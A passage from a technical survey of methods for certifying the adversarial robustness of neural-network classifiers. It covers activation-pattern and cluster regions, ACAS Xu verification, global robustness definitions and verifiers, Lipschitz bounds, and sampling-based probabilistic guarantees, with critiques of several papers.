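This also affects their combination of patterns with balls. They took seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples at the competition's radii and restricted the verifier to inputs that lie in the ball and match the pattern. At δ = 0.99, it could certify six of the seven at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with δ lowered to 0.90, it certified three of seven images at radius 0.12, and only against one wrong class each. The network still misclassifies the adversarial examples, but the combined condition excludes them.

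Patterns may be more useful as a filter. At δ = 0.99, 7,815 of the 7,839 matches on the test set (99.7%) were with the pattern of the right digit. A program could accept predictions that match and send the rest to a person, much as with the traffic-sign certificates earlier. Geng and colleagues also tried this on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network for which they could estimate patterns but not verify them. They altered correctly classified images until the network misclassified them, and none of the altered images matched the pattern of the original class. However, the attacks they describe were designed only to change the class. An attacker who knew about the filter could also try to preserve the pattern.

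### Regions built from clusters

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) keeps its regions in the input space but uses the data to set their location and size. It starts with all the inputs whose correct labels are known and groups them with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups of nearby points, with k equal to the number of labels. It then divides any group that contains more than one label, and repeats this until every group has a single label. In a small example with stars and circles in the plane, two mixed groups become three groups of stars and two of circles.

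Each group has a centre and a radius, which is the distance from the centre to its farthest member. A verifier then checks the region against one wrong label at a time. A region can be safe against some wrong labels but not others. For a network that reads traffic lights, it might be enough to prove that it never labels a green light red, even if it sometimes labels one yellow. On MNIST and on a network for aircraft collision avoidance, Gopinath and colleagues found several completely safe regions and others that were safe only against particular labels.

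A cluster can cover the space between known inputs. It has a clearer meaning than an activation pattern because its shape doesn't depend on the network. But the method must assume that all inputs in a cluster share one true label, although only the known members have been checked. Gopinath and colleagues expect this assumption to hold deep inside a cluster but acknowledge that labels may differ near its edge, where data are sparse.

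The University of York suggests using verified regions of this kind as run-time guards, or giving them to a safety controller in searchable form. Such a guard would accept the network's output only when the input lies in a verified region. How often that happens depends on how much of the input distribution's probability the regions cover.

### Networks with few inputs

Full coverage is realistic when a network has only a few inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and output one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

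Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier could check in about 28 hours at one second per box. Dividing each range into 100 parts would give 10¹⁰ boxes and take over 300 years, so verifiers use branch and bound, which divides only the boxes they can't settle. Engineers can therefore check whether a rule holds for every state in a large part of the domain, such as all encounters in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, without choosing sample points.

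Even a few local regions can cover a noticeable share of a small input space. Geng and colleagues mapped the area in which an ACAS Xu network advises a weak left turn during a head-on encounter, and measured how much of that area different regions cover.

| Certified regions | Share of the weak-left area covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.2% |
| A separate activation pattern for each of the three points | 7.6% |
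| One pattern common to the three points | 10.6% |
| One pattern learned from the whole area | 26.4% |
| The same pattern after removing unnecessary neurons | 32.4% |

Three boxes cover 4% of this area, while 60,000 balls cover almost none of the MNIST image space. But even the best single pattern leaves most of the area uncovered, because the area has an irregular shape.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) describes the exact mapping of every safe part of a domain as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem. Its method, ε-ProVe, instead uses statistics to find a lower bound on the safe area that holds with a stated probability.

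In the ForMuLA project (2023), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried these methods on an industrial network. The network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment so that ground crews can plan maintenance. The partners combined formal verification with statistical methods to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that the tools need further development to handle models with many inputs. For MLEAP, a separate research project that it began with other partners in 2022, EASA selected ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance. Of these three cases, only ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for a verifier to search the whole domain, since a recording or a photograph contains thousands of numbers.

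## Requiring robustness at every input

Since certified balls cover almost none of the space of images, another approach is to prove a single statement about the whole input space. The simplest candidate is local robustness with the same radius ε at every input:

for every x and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

This is the local condition from the first section, except that x is now any input instead of one given photograph.

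### Why no useful classifier can meet it

Suppose a classifier gives different classes to two inputs a and b. The straight line from a to b can be divided into steps no longer than ε, and the class must change during at least one of them. The two ends of that step are at most ε apart but have different classes, which violates the condition. In the running example, with steps of 0.05 from 0.30 to 0.90, the class changes between 0.60 and 0.65. A smaller ε only requires more steps, so a classifier can meet the condition only if it gives every input the same class.

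The proof works only if short steps can connect any two inputs in the input space. Images meet this requirement because a blend of two images is also an image. The proof still holds when pixels are rounded to 256 levels, as long as ε is at least one level. But if inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 were impossible, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 would meet the condition for every ε below 0.2.

Categorical inputs, such as a person's occupation, create gaps of this kind. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that rely on these gaps. They divide the input space by its categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. This does not suit image classifiers, which have to give different predictions for images that differ only in continuous features.

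The walk also reaches an input with no certified radius, the point on the line where the class first changes. Every ball around this point, however small, contains inputs of both classes. In the running example, the point is 0.6.

### Whether the proof undermines certificates

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-constant classifier. They start from a published definition, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is "constant within some set around x". They express this definition as the formula above and apply the impossibility proof. They hold that results from the yearly verification competition that show a network to be robust are "necessarily incorrect".

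Their formula is stricter than the definition they quote, because the definition allows the set around x to be smaller for some inputs than for others. In the running example, the certified radius is |x − 0.6|, which is positive everywhere except at 0.6. The classifier therefore meets the quoted definition at every input except 0.6, but fails the formula at every radius.

The conclusion about the competition does not follow either, because a typical task there concerns a single image, and the proof does not affect certificates at specific points. In the running example, the classifier predicts 0 everywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, even though there is no certificate at 0.6.

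The objection does hold against claims about all inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva's linear classifier from the first section has a certificate of radius 0.005 at each of its five training points, but it gives 0.694 and 0.695 different classes, so it is not robust at that radius on every input. Izza and Marques-Silva also used an automated solver to search for such pairs in binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. They allowed only the smallest possible change, to a single feature, and found counterexamples in every experiment.

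Such pairs always exist, so finding one tells us little about how the classifier will perform in use. To judge that, we need the probability that an input lies near the boundary. In the running example, this probability is 0.10 at radius 0.05 and 0.01 at radius 0.005. It would be 1 at radius 0.05 if all inputs fell between 0.55 and 0.65. The impossibility proof is the same in all these cases because it shows only that some inputs lack a certificate, not how common they are.

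Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They object that people have to infer the input distribution from a tiny fraction of the input space and may get it wrong. This is a serious problem for any estimate based on a test set. They also note that an unlikely input is still possible. That rules out an absolute guarantee, but not a statement about probabilities such as certified robust accuracy.

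Their remaining objection is that using a distribution to choose the balls is inconsistent with treating every input in a ball as possible, as verifiers do. This seems mistaken, because a certificate for the whole ball still covers the likely inputs, even though checking the unlikely ones too makes it harder to obtain.

### Definitions that useful classifiers can meet

Several definitions keep the idea of a guarantee for all inputs but relax it near the decision boundary. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, proposed limiting the change in the network's scores instead of forbidding any change of class. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula. Write fₖ(x) for the score of class k, and D for the part of the input space under study. The condition is

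for all x, x′ in D with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every class k: |fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)| < δ.

Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can now have different classes, provided that their scores are similar. Users of a classifier usually want to know where the class stays the same, which can be derived from the condition. Within distance ε of an input, the top score falls by less than δ and every other score rises by less than δ, so the class cannot change within that distance if the margin at the input is at least 2δ.

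Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier abstain. They add an output ⊥, meaning "no prediction", and require that

for all x, x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥.

The classifier must abstain throughout a band at least ε wide between any two classes. It can do this by abstaining on every input without a certificate of radius ε/2. If two inputs at most ε apart have such certificates, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so both predictions must equal the prediction at the midpoint. For ε = 0.05 in the running example, the classifier abstains between 0.575 and 0.625, or on 5% of inputs. An attacker can still make the classifier abstain by moving 0.63 to 0.60, but cannot change one answer into another by moving an input 0.05 or less.

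Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these probabilities. They require that

for all x, x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ: F(x) = F(x′).

This assumes that a good network is unsure near its decision boundaries. It also rules out a case that may be harmless. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The condition with κ = 0.8 fails, even though an operator who rejects all predictions below 80% confidence would never act on "cat".

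*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a weaker, symmetric version, which requires the two inputs to get the same class only if the confidence exceeds the threshold at both. This is the same as Leino and colleagues' condition for a classifier that abstains when its confidence is too low.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use the margin instead of the softmax probability, and look for the smallest margin that guarantees robustness. For a class c, this is the smallest δ such that

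for every x that the network assigns to c with a margin of at least δ, no allowed change to x alters the class.

The allowed changes can be those within an L-infinity ball, or they can be shifts, rotations, brightness changes or a black patch over part of the image. In the running example, the smallest margin for class 0 at radius 0.05 is 0.05.

Thresholds for different networks are not comparable. If we multiply the weight and the constant in the running example by 100, every prediction and every certificate stays the same, but the smallest margin rises from 0.05 to 5. The confidence at a distance of 0.05 from the boundary rises from 0.51 to 0.99, so the threshold κ has to rise too.

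A useless network can also meet any of these conditions by giving nearly constant scores, abstaining on every input or never reaching the threshold. With the original weight, the running example's confidence is at most 0.65, so it would meet the condition for κ = 0.7 even if no input were robust. A global proof is therefore informative only if we also know the share of inputs it applies to.

### How far sampling falls short

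Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient margin. A successful attack on an input gives a lower bound, because the smallest sufficient margin must be larger than that input's margin. A proof that no attack succeeds above some margin gives an upper bound. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

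In one test, the attack blackened a 3-by-3-pixel square in the centre of an MNIST image, with the aim of changing the prediction from 2 to 3. VHAGaR found the exact bound within the limit, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried to find the bound by attacking samples, which can only give a lower bound. Across their experiments, VHAGaR's lower bound was 9.2 times the one from dataset images and 25.6 times the one from random points in the input space. Someone who examined only the dataset could therefore badly underestimate the margin needed for a guarantee at every input.

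However, VHAGaR also considers images that look like noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say the definition could in theory cover only meaningful images, but that this requires a formal description of them, which generally does not exist. The margin needed for images that people would submit may be much lower than the global bound.

### Two copies of the network

Global conditions are harder to check than local ones because both of the inputs being compared can vary. In local robustness, the centre is fixed and its class is known, so one run of the network is enough to recognise a counterexample. Boetius and Leue point out that a counterexample to global robustness must be a pair of inputs. Verifiers therefore usually analyse two copies of the network together, with their inputs constrained to be at most ε apart.

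Boetius and Leue show how to do this with existing software. They add a small hand-built network before the two copies to generate every allowed pair of inputs, and another after them whose output is non-negative exactly when the pair meets the condition. Together, these form one large network that a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can process.

Two copies of the network contain twice as many ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so in the worst case a verifier has to check 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs, and doubling n squares that number. The larger input region also makes the proof harder. Many ReLUs cannot change state within a small ball, but fewer stay fixed over a large region. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

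Bounding the two copies separately also loses information. Suppose x and x′ both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. A neuron that computes ReLU(x) outputs a value between 0 and 1 in each copy, so the separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1. The true difference is at most 0.1, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Newer verifiers reduce this loss by tracking the difference from layer to layer.

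TwoSafe, the verifier that Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, works this way. It also avoids most of the difficulty of the softmax, because it can check a condition on the scores without calculating any probabilities. If the top class has a probability above τ, every other class has a probability below 1 − τ, so the margin must exceed ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9.

When its bounds are too loose, TwoSafe divides the problem into parts that overlap slightly, because cutting the input region in half would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

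Athavale and colleagues tested confidence thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99 with a two-hour limit. The table shows the lowest threshold at which they completed a proof and how long that proof took.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Threshold applies to one input | Threshold applies to both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
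| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

This is a large advance on the 2024 method, which handled at most 15 ReLUs and ran out of memory on the activity network. The activity result also covers the network's whole input space. Every sensor value is scaled to between −1 and 1, so the radius of 0.01 is 1/200 of the range. At this radius and a confidence threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found two nearby inputs that the network puts in different classes, both with confidence above 0.6, which is a real violation of the symmetric condition.

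Run time depends on more than network size. The activity network is the largest of the three but was by far the quickest to verify at radius 0.001 and threshold 0.6. Its training included a penalty on large weights, which is known to make some other verification tasks easier.

The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks because it covers only a small box of inputs, in which three of the five input variables can barely vary. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in that box that reaches the required confidence, though they did not search thoroughly. If no such input exists, the condition holds trivially and guarantees nothing.

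In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify larger networks, but they use the bounded-change condition and apply it to one output at a time. Their verifier, SABRE, first runs an existing method that only computes bounds. If that fails, SABRE splits the problem according to whether the difference between two corresponding neurons is positive or negative.

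| Network | Neurons | Time limit | Problems | Solved by bounds alone | Also solved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 7 min | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 min | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 min | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 30 to 120 min | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| German traffic signs | 6,287 | 30 to 120 min | 117 | 9 | 33 |

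The two stages together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. On average, SABRE used about 20% of the time limit for ACAS Xu (86 seconds) and 66% for the convolutional MNIST network (about 400 seconds). On CIFAR-10, splitting on individual neurons solved up to 31 additional problems, compared with 23 for SABRE's method.

For the image networks, "global" covers only a small region around one image. Fukuda and colleagues let each pixel of the image vary by between 2/256 and 12/256, then compare all pairs of inputs within that box that are at most 1/256 to 3/256 apart. This covers more than a local certificate, which compares each input only with the centre. But even the largest box fills no more than about 10^−806 of the space of MNIST images, so these results do not extend to images far from the chosen one.

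### A radius at every input

A global Lipschitz bound is much cheaper, because it doesn't require a search over pairs. It uses the constant L from the first section, which limits how fast the margin m(x) can change, and certifies the prediction at x within distance

r(x) = m(x)/L.

This formula gives a radius at every input, including untested ones. The radius shrinks to zero as x approaches the decision boundary, so the formula does not contradict the impossibility proof.

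The usual way to find L is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU contributes a factor of 1. In the two-neuron network from the first section, both matrices have norm √2, so L = 2 for L2 distance. At (0.5, 0.4) the margin is 0.8 and the formula gives a radius of 0.4, which is the distance to the boundary. At (−0.5, 0.6) the margin is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.05, although the boundary is about 0.07 away, because the margin changes there at a rate below L.

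The number of inputs that get a useful radius depends on their margins and on how tight L is. In the running example, the best value is L = 1, and 90% of inputs get a radius above 0.05. With a loose bound of L = 10 for the same classifier, an input needs a margin above 0.5 to get that radius, so only the 10% of inputs below 0.1 qualify.

Global Lipschitz bounds on ordinary networks are usually too large to be useful, so Leino and colleagues build the bound into the network during training. They add an extra class, ⊥, whose score is the highest that any competing class could reach relative to the predicted class within distance ε. If ⊥ scores higher than the predicted class, the network abstains. No training example is labelled ⊥, so ordinary training pushes the network towards predictions that are both correct and certified, and therefore towards a smaller Lipschitz bound.

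They also prove that if local Lipschitz bounds can certify a network's predictions on any given finite set of inputs, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those inputs and can certify them all with a single global bound, which holds across the whole input space. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this classifier, or how it will treat inputs outside the set.

On MNIST, their network reached a certified robust accuracy of 63% at L2 radius 1.58. The Lipschitz formula applies to every possible image, but the 63% was measured on a sample of images.

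### Certifying each input as it arrives

A program can try to certify each new input as it arrives and abstain if it cannot. A certificate proves that the prediction for that input is stable, so nobody has to infer this from test images. Estimating how often the program will abstain still requires test images. If the inputs change once the program is in use, it may abstain more often, but the certificates it issues remain valid.

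The check has to be fast enough for the application. Randomized smoothing and the stronger verifiers can take seconds to minutes per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. With a global Lipschitz bound, developers calculate L once after training, and each check then adds almost no time to running the network.

A proof of Athavale and colleagues' original condition can serve the same purpose. Once a verifier proves the condition for a threshold κ and radius ε, every prediction with confidence above κ has a certificate of radius ε. A single proof, done in advance in about two hours, could replace a separate proof for each input, as long as the inputs stay within the region it covers. A weaker version, which needs to hold only with high probability, is easier to check by sampling.

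None of these methods uses the true label at run time, so the program can still certify a wrong prediction, as it would at 0.53 in the running example.

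## Probability guarantees from sampled local checks

Balls of radius 0.2 around the MNIST training images covered none of the test images, so certificates for the training images do not determine the prediction for a new image. They can still show how likely a verifier is to certify a ball around the new image.

If a verifier certifies all of 459 random inputs at a radius chosen in advance, then by the earlier rule for samples without failures, a failure rate of 1% or more is implausible. With a failure rate that high, the probability of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. The rule applies to new inputs drawn the same way, even if they are far from every input in the sample.

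A useful classifier will usually fail such a test unless the claim is limited to predictions above a confidence threshold. But the calculation for 459 inputs no longer holds if someone picks the threshold and radius after seeing the results. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee that holds for every threshold and radius at once.

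### Two numbers per input

Write ρ for the radius, since ε now stands for a small probability. Let rob(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and conf(x) the network's confidence at x. Blohm and colleagues replace each sampled input with this pair of numbers. For the five tested inputs of the running example, the pairs are:

| Input | rob(x) | conf(x) |
|---|---|---|
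| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Each input x is now a point in a plane, with robustness rob(x) on the horizontal axis and confidence conf(x) on the vertical axis. An input is a counterexample to the claim that predictions with confidence of at least κ are robust at radius ρ if rob(x) < ρ and conf(x) ≥ κ. These counterexamples lie in the upper left corner of the plane, and ρ and κ set the corner's boundaries.

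None of the five points lies in the corner for ρ = 0.05 and κ = 0.5, but the corner has probability 0.10 because it contains every input within 0.05 of the threshold at 0.6. Five points are too few to rule out a probability of that size.

### A sample that misses no likely corner

An ε-net is a sample with at least one point in every region of probability ε or more, so any region that contains none of its points has probability below ε.

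Nobody can check directly whether a given sample is an ε-net, because that depends on the unknown input distribution. But a large enough random sample is one with probability at least 1 − δ. Blohm and colleagues show that a sample of size s is large enough if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For corners, d is 2. If one point has low robustness and low confidence and another has higher values of both, a corner can contain both points, neither, or either one alone. Corners can't pick out every subset of three points, because any corner that contains both the most robust point and the least confident one contains all three.

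The sample size s appears on both sides, so it has to be found numerically. For ε = δ = 0.01, the factor in front is 288.5 and the bracket is 4.61 + 19.04, plus a negligible last term. The smallest sufficient s is 6,824.

The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If the real sample missed a corner of probability ε, the second would almost always have at least εs/2 points there. But when the combined 2s points are split at random into two halves, the chance that a particular half gets none of the corner's points is at most 2^(−εs/2), or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for s = 6,824. Corners can pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the combined points, or about 190 million. Multiplying the two numbers gives just under 0.01.

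A guarantee for all corners therefore needs about 15 times as many inputs as the 459 for a single corner fixed beforehand. Much of that increase comes from using a general theorem whose bound is loose, and a more direct argument for corners needs only about 1,300 inputs. Suppose we choose 1,000 confidence thresholds so that at most 0.1% of inputs fall between one and the next, and for each threshold take the smallest corner with a probability of at least 0.9%. Any corner with a probability of 1% or more then contains one of these 1,000 corners, and 1,274 random inputs have a 99% chance of including at least one from each of the 1,000.

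Neither calculation includes the number of pixels. The number of boxes needed to cover the space of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but an ε-net only needs a point in each likely corner of a plane, which has two dimensions whatever the size of the images. The number of classes and the network's design are absent for the same reason, though they still affect how long each local check takes and how large the radii are.

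### From an empty corner to a statement about confident predictions

An empty corner shows that the probability of an input being both confident and non-robust is below ε. This could be true merely because confident predictions are rare. If only 0.5% of inputs reach the threshold κ, the probability is below 1% even when none of them is robust. Blohm and colleagues therefore divide by a lower bound p_min on the probability of reaching the threshold:

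P(rob(x) < ρ, given that conf(x) ≥ κ) < ε / p_min.

The same sample supplies p_min. Two statements must now both hold, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability δ, which raises the sample size from 6,824 to 7,042. About 1,650 of the sampled inputs (23.5%) must reach κ to establish that at least 20% of all inputs do. With ε = 0.01, fewer than 5% of the predictions at or above κ are then non-robust at ρ.

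For each threshold, the method reports the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. In the running example with no threshold, this radius would almost certainly be below 0.001, since some of the 7,042 inputs would fall very close to the boundary at 0.6. Inputs reach a confidence of about 0.5125 at a distance of 0.05 from the boundary, so with that confidence as the threshold, the reported radius would be at least 0.05.

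The reported radii form a staircase that rises with confidence. A user can look up the radius for a new input's own confidence, but the guarantee is then weaker. If the staircase has k steps, the probability that the new input's true radius is below the reported one is less than kε. The staircases in the experiments had between 3 and 60 steps.

### Results on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks, half with ordinary training and half with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They used two local checkers, the verifier auto_LiRPA and the attack projected gradient descent (PGD). The verifier propagates bounds through the network to compute a certified radius. The attack repeatedly moves an image a small step in a direction that makes a change of class more likely, and they recorded the distance at which the class first changed.

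The PGD runs used 989,534 images each, with ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, so at most 1% of sufficiently confident predictions should have fallen below the reported radius. The slower verifier used 31,635 images, with a limit of 5%. δ was 0.01 in both cases. Blohm and colleagues then checked the reported radii on 10,000 test images, using both the limit for each threshold and the limit for the whole staircase.

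| Network | Parameters | Checker | Consistent runs, ordinary training | Consistent runs, TRADES | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | PGD | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 | under 1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | about 245 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | PGD | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 5 and 133 |
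| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 39 and 308 |

Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee (78 of 80 with the verifier and 133 of 150 with PGD). The failure rate of 8.3% is well above the permitted 1%. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the failures to particular splits of the data. Without the two groups of 25 runs that had the most failures, 5 of 180 runs failed, or 2.8%. That is closer to 1%, but they chose which groups to leave out after seeing the results.

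Some failures may come from a noisy test rather than a wrong guarantee. At the highest confidence thresholds in the PGD runs, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images remain, so two non-robust images are enough to exceed the 1% limit. Most of the violations were also small.

The way Blohm and colleagues obtained their samples is a bigger concern. They did not have a million new images, so they picked images at random from the fifth of the training set that the network had not seen and added Gaussian noise. The samples therefore came from only 12,000 different images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, each used roughly 80 to 100 times. Strictly, the guarantee covers only further noisy copies of those images.

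Blohm and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for samples from a slightly different distribution. If Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the PGD settings, a Λ of 0.005 raises the limit from 1% to 102%, which guarantees nothing. Only differences in robustness and confidence matter here, and these may be much smaller than the differences between the images. Blohm and colleagues do not measure them, so the 211 consistent runs, rather than the theorem, are the evidence that the guarantee also holds for real images.

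The method's main practical advantage is that it can handle a network with 9.5 million parameters, which is far too large for exact global verifiers. Blohm and colleagues also claim that it describes robustness better than the best earlier sampling methods, but their results table covers only their own method.

### When the local checker is an attack

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it proves local robustness, −1 if it finds a nearby input that the network classifies differently, and 0 if it reaches no conclusion. An attack can return only −1 or 0.

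For any input x, a sound verifier certifies a radius of at most rob(x), and an attack succeeds only at a distance of at least rob(x). Every input that is non-robust at ρ therefore has a certified radius below ρ, so if few inputs have a certified radius that small, no more than those few can be non-robust at ρ. The same inference doesn't hold for attack distances, because an input can be non-robust at ρ even if the attack found no adversarial example within ρ.

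Suppose that 20% of inputs have an adversarial example within ρ, but PGD never finds one. The corner for ρ will then be empty in every sample, however large. With a million images, we would conclude that fewer than 0.01% of inputs are both confident and non-robust, when the true share could be 20%. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, but it doesn't reveal counterexamples that the attack always misses.

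All the CIFAR-10 results in the table, including those for the largest network, come from the PGD attack. They bound how often this attack, with up to 500 small steps, will succeed on new images, but they don't account for adversarial examples that the attack misses. Testing the reported radii on other images with the same attack cannot reveal those examples either.

Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that adversarial training also uses attacks, so the attack used to test a network may not be independent of it, and ranking networks by their accuracy under attack may not give their true order.

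Proofs avoid this problem, but they take longer. For the convolutional MNIST network, auto_LiRPA needed about half a second per image, while PGD needed about two milliseconds on the larger VGG11 network with ordinary training. An incomplete verifier also underestimates the radii, which weakens the guarantee without making it false. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen observe that most verifiers handle balls one by one even when the inputs are similar. Verifying similar balls together could make larger samples practical.

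### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

Other methods also choose the perturbation at random instead of searching for the worst case. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines an input's local robustness risk as the share of the ball around it on which the prediction changes. The paper's cumulative robustness function R(t) is the probability that a random input has a risk of at most t.

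The inputs come from a generative program that builds handwritten characters from a hierarchy of random choices. It can supply any number of new characters, so there is no need to reuse a few thousand images. It also avoids the meaningless images that uniform sampling from the whole input space would yield. The result holds for the characters people write only if the program imitates those characters well.

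The local risk is hard to measure because it can be extremely small. If it is 10⁻¹⁰, a sample of 100,000 random perturbations will almost never include one that changes the prediction. Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which starts with 200 random perturbations and keeps the 20 that come closest to changing the prediction. It makes randomly varied copies of these to get back to 200, then repeats the selection. Each round narrows the search to a part of the ball with about a tenth of the probability of the last, so measuring a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 15 rounds.

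This takes nearly two minutes per character, so they ran it on only 60 of 800 characters and predicted the risk for the others. The prediction assumes that the network's margin over the ball roughly follows a bell curve, with a mean and spread that can be estimated from 200 ordinary perturbations. A regression on the 60 measured characters then corrects the predictions. The approximation worked better at small radii.

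For one network that recognises 50 kinds of character, the estimates were R(10⁻⁵) = 95.0%, R(10⁻¹⁰) = 86.4% and R(10⁻¹⁵) = 73.5%. Their standard deviations over 30 repetitions were 0.4, 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points. These figures measure only how much the estimates vary from run to run. They don't include any error from the program or the bell curve, because that would affect all 30 runs alike.

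The drop from 95.0% to 73.5% suggests that many characters have adversarial examples that random perturbations would practically never hit. Even 10⁻¹⁵ is a large share of a 784-dimensional ball. Fixing whether each pixel goes up or down leaves 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about 10⁻²³⁶, and an attacker can go straight to the worst such region. The share of characters with no adversarial example is therefore at most about 73.5%, and possibly much lower.

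Mu and Lim remove the tolerance t by averaging. Their measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the network gives x′ the correct label of x, where x is a random input and x′ is a random point in the ball around x. In the running example at radius 0.05, tower robustness is 0.90 and certified robust accuracy is 0.85. Tower robustness is never lower than certified robust accuracy, because if an input is correctly classified and certified, the network gives the right label at every point in its ball.

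To bound it, they test random points around each image and ask whether the network mislabels at most a share κ of the ball. They use an exact binomial test with an error rate of α. With κ = α = 0.1, an image passes if the network labels 22 random points correctly. If a share q of images pass, they derive these bounds on tower robustness:

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α) and 1 − κ + κq/(1 − α).

The lower bound is valid, but a sign error in the derivation makes it lower than necessary. The denominator should be 1 − α. For a network that passes on every image with κ = α = 0.1, the published formula gives 74% and the corrected one gives 90%. Both bounds also treat q as known, but 10,000 test images only provide an estimate of it.

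On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best of six networks, trained with a method designed for random perturbations, had a lower bound of over 90.6%. Random noise is much easier to withstand than the worst perturbation, and the certified robust accuracy that Melis and colleagues reported at this radius was 35.84%.

Mu and Lim defend the average by arguing that the expected share of errors is what matters in practice, since we cannot know in advance whether a new input has adversarial examples nearby. That is reasonable for sensor noise. But they also call their lower bound a guarantee of adversarial robustness, which it is not. Adversarial robustness is at most as high as tower robustness, so a lower bound on tower robustness does not rule out an adversarial example in every ball.

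| Method | What is random | What it assumes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blohm and colleagues | The input | Independent inputs from the distribution of interest, and a sound local checker | The share of confident predictions that are non-robust at radius ρ |
| Li and colleagues | The input and the perturbation | A realistic generative program, margins close to a bell curve, and a regression that holds for unmeasured inputs | The share of inputs whose prediction changes on at most a share t of the ball |
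| Mu and Lim | The input and the perturbation | Independent inputs, and a true label that stays the same within the ball | Average accuracy at random points in the ball |

### The probability that remains

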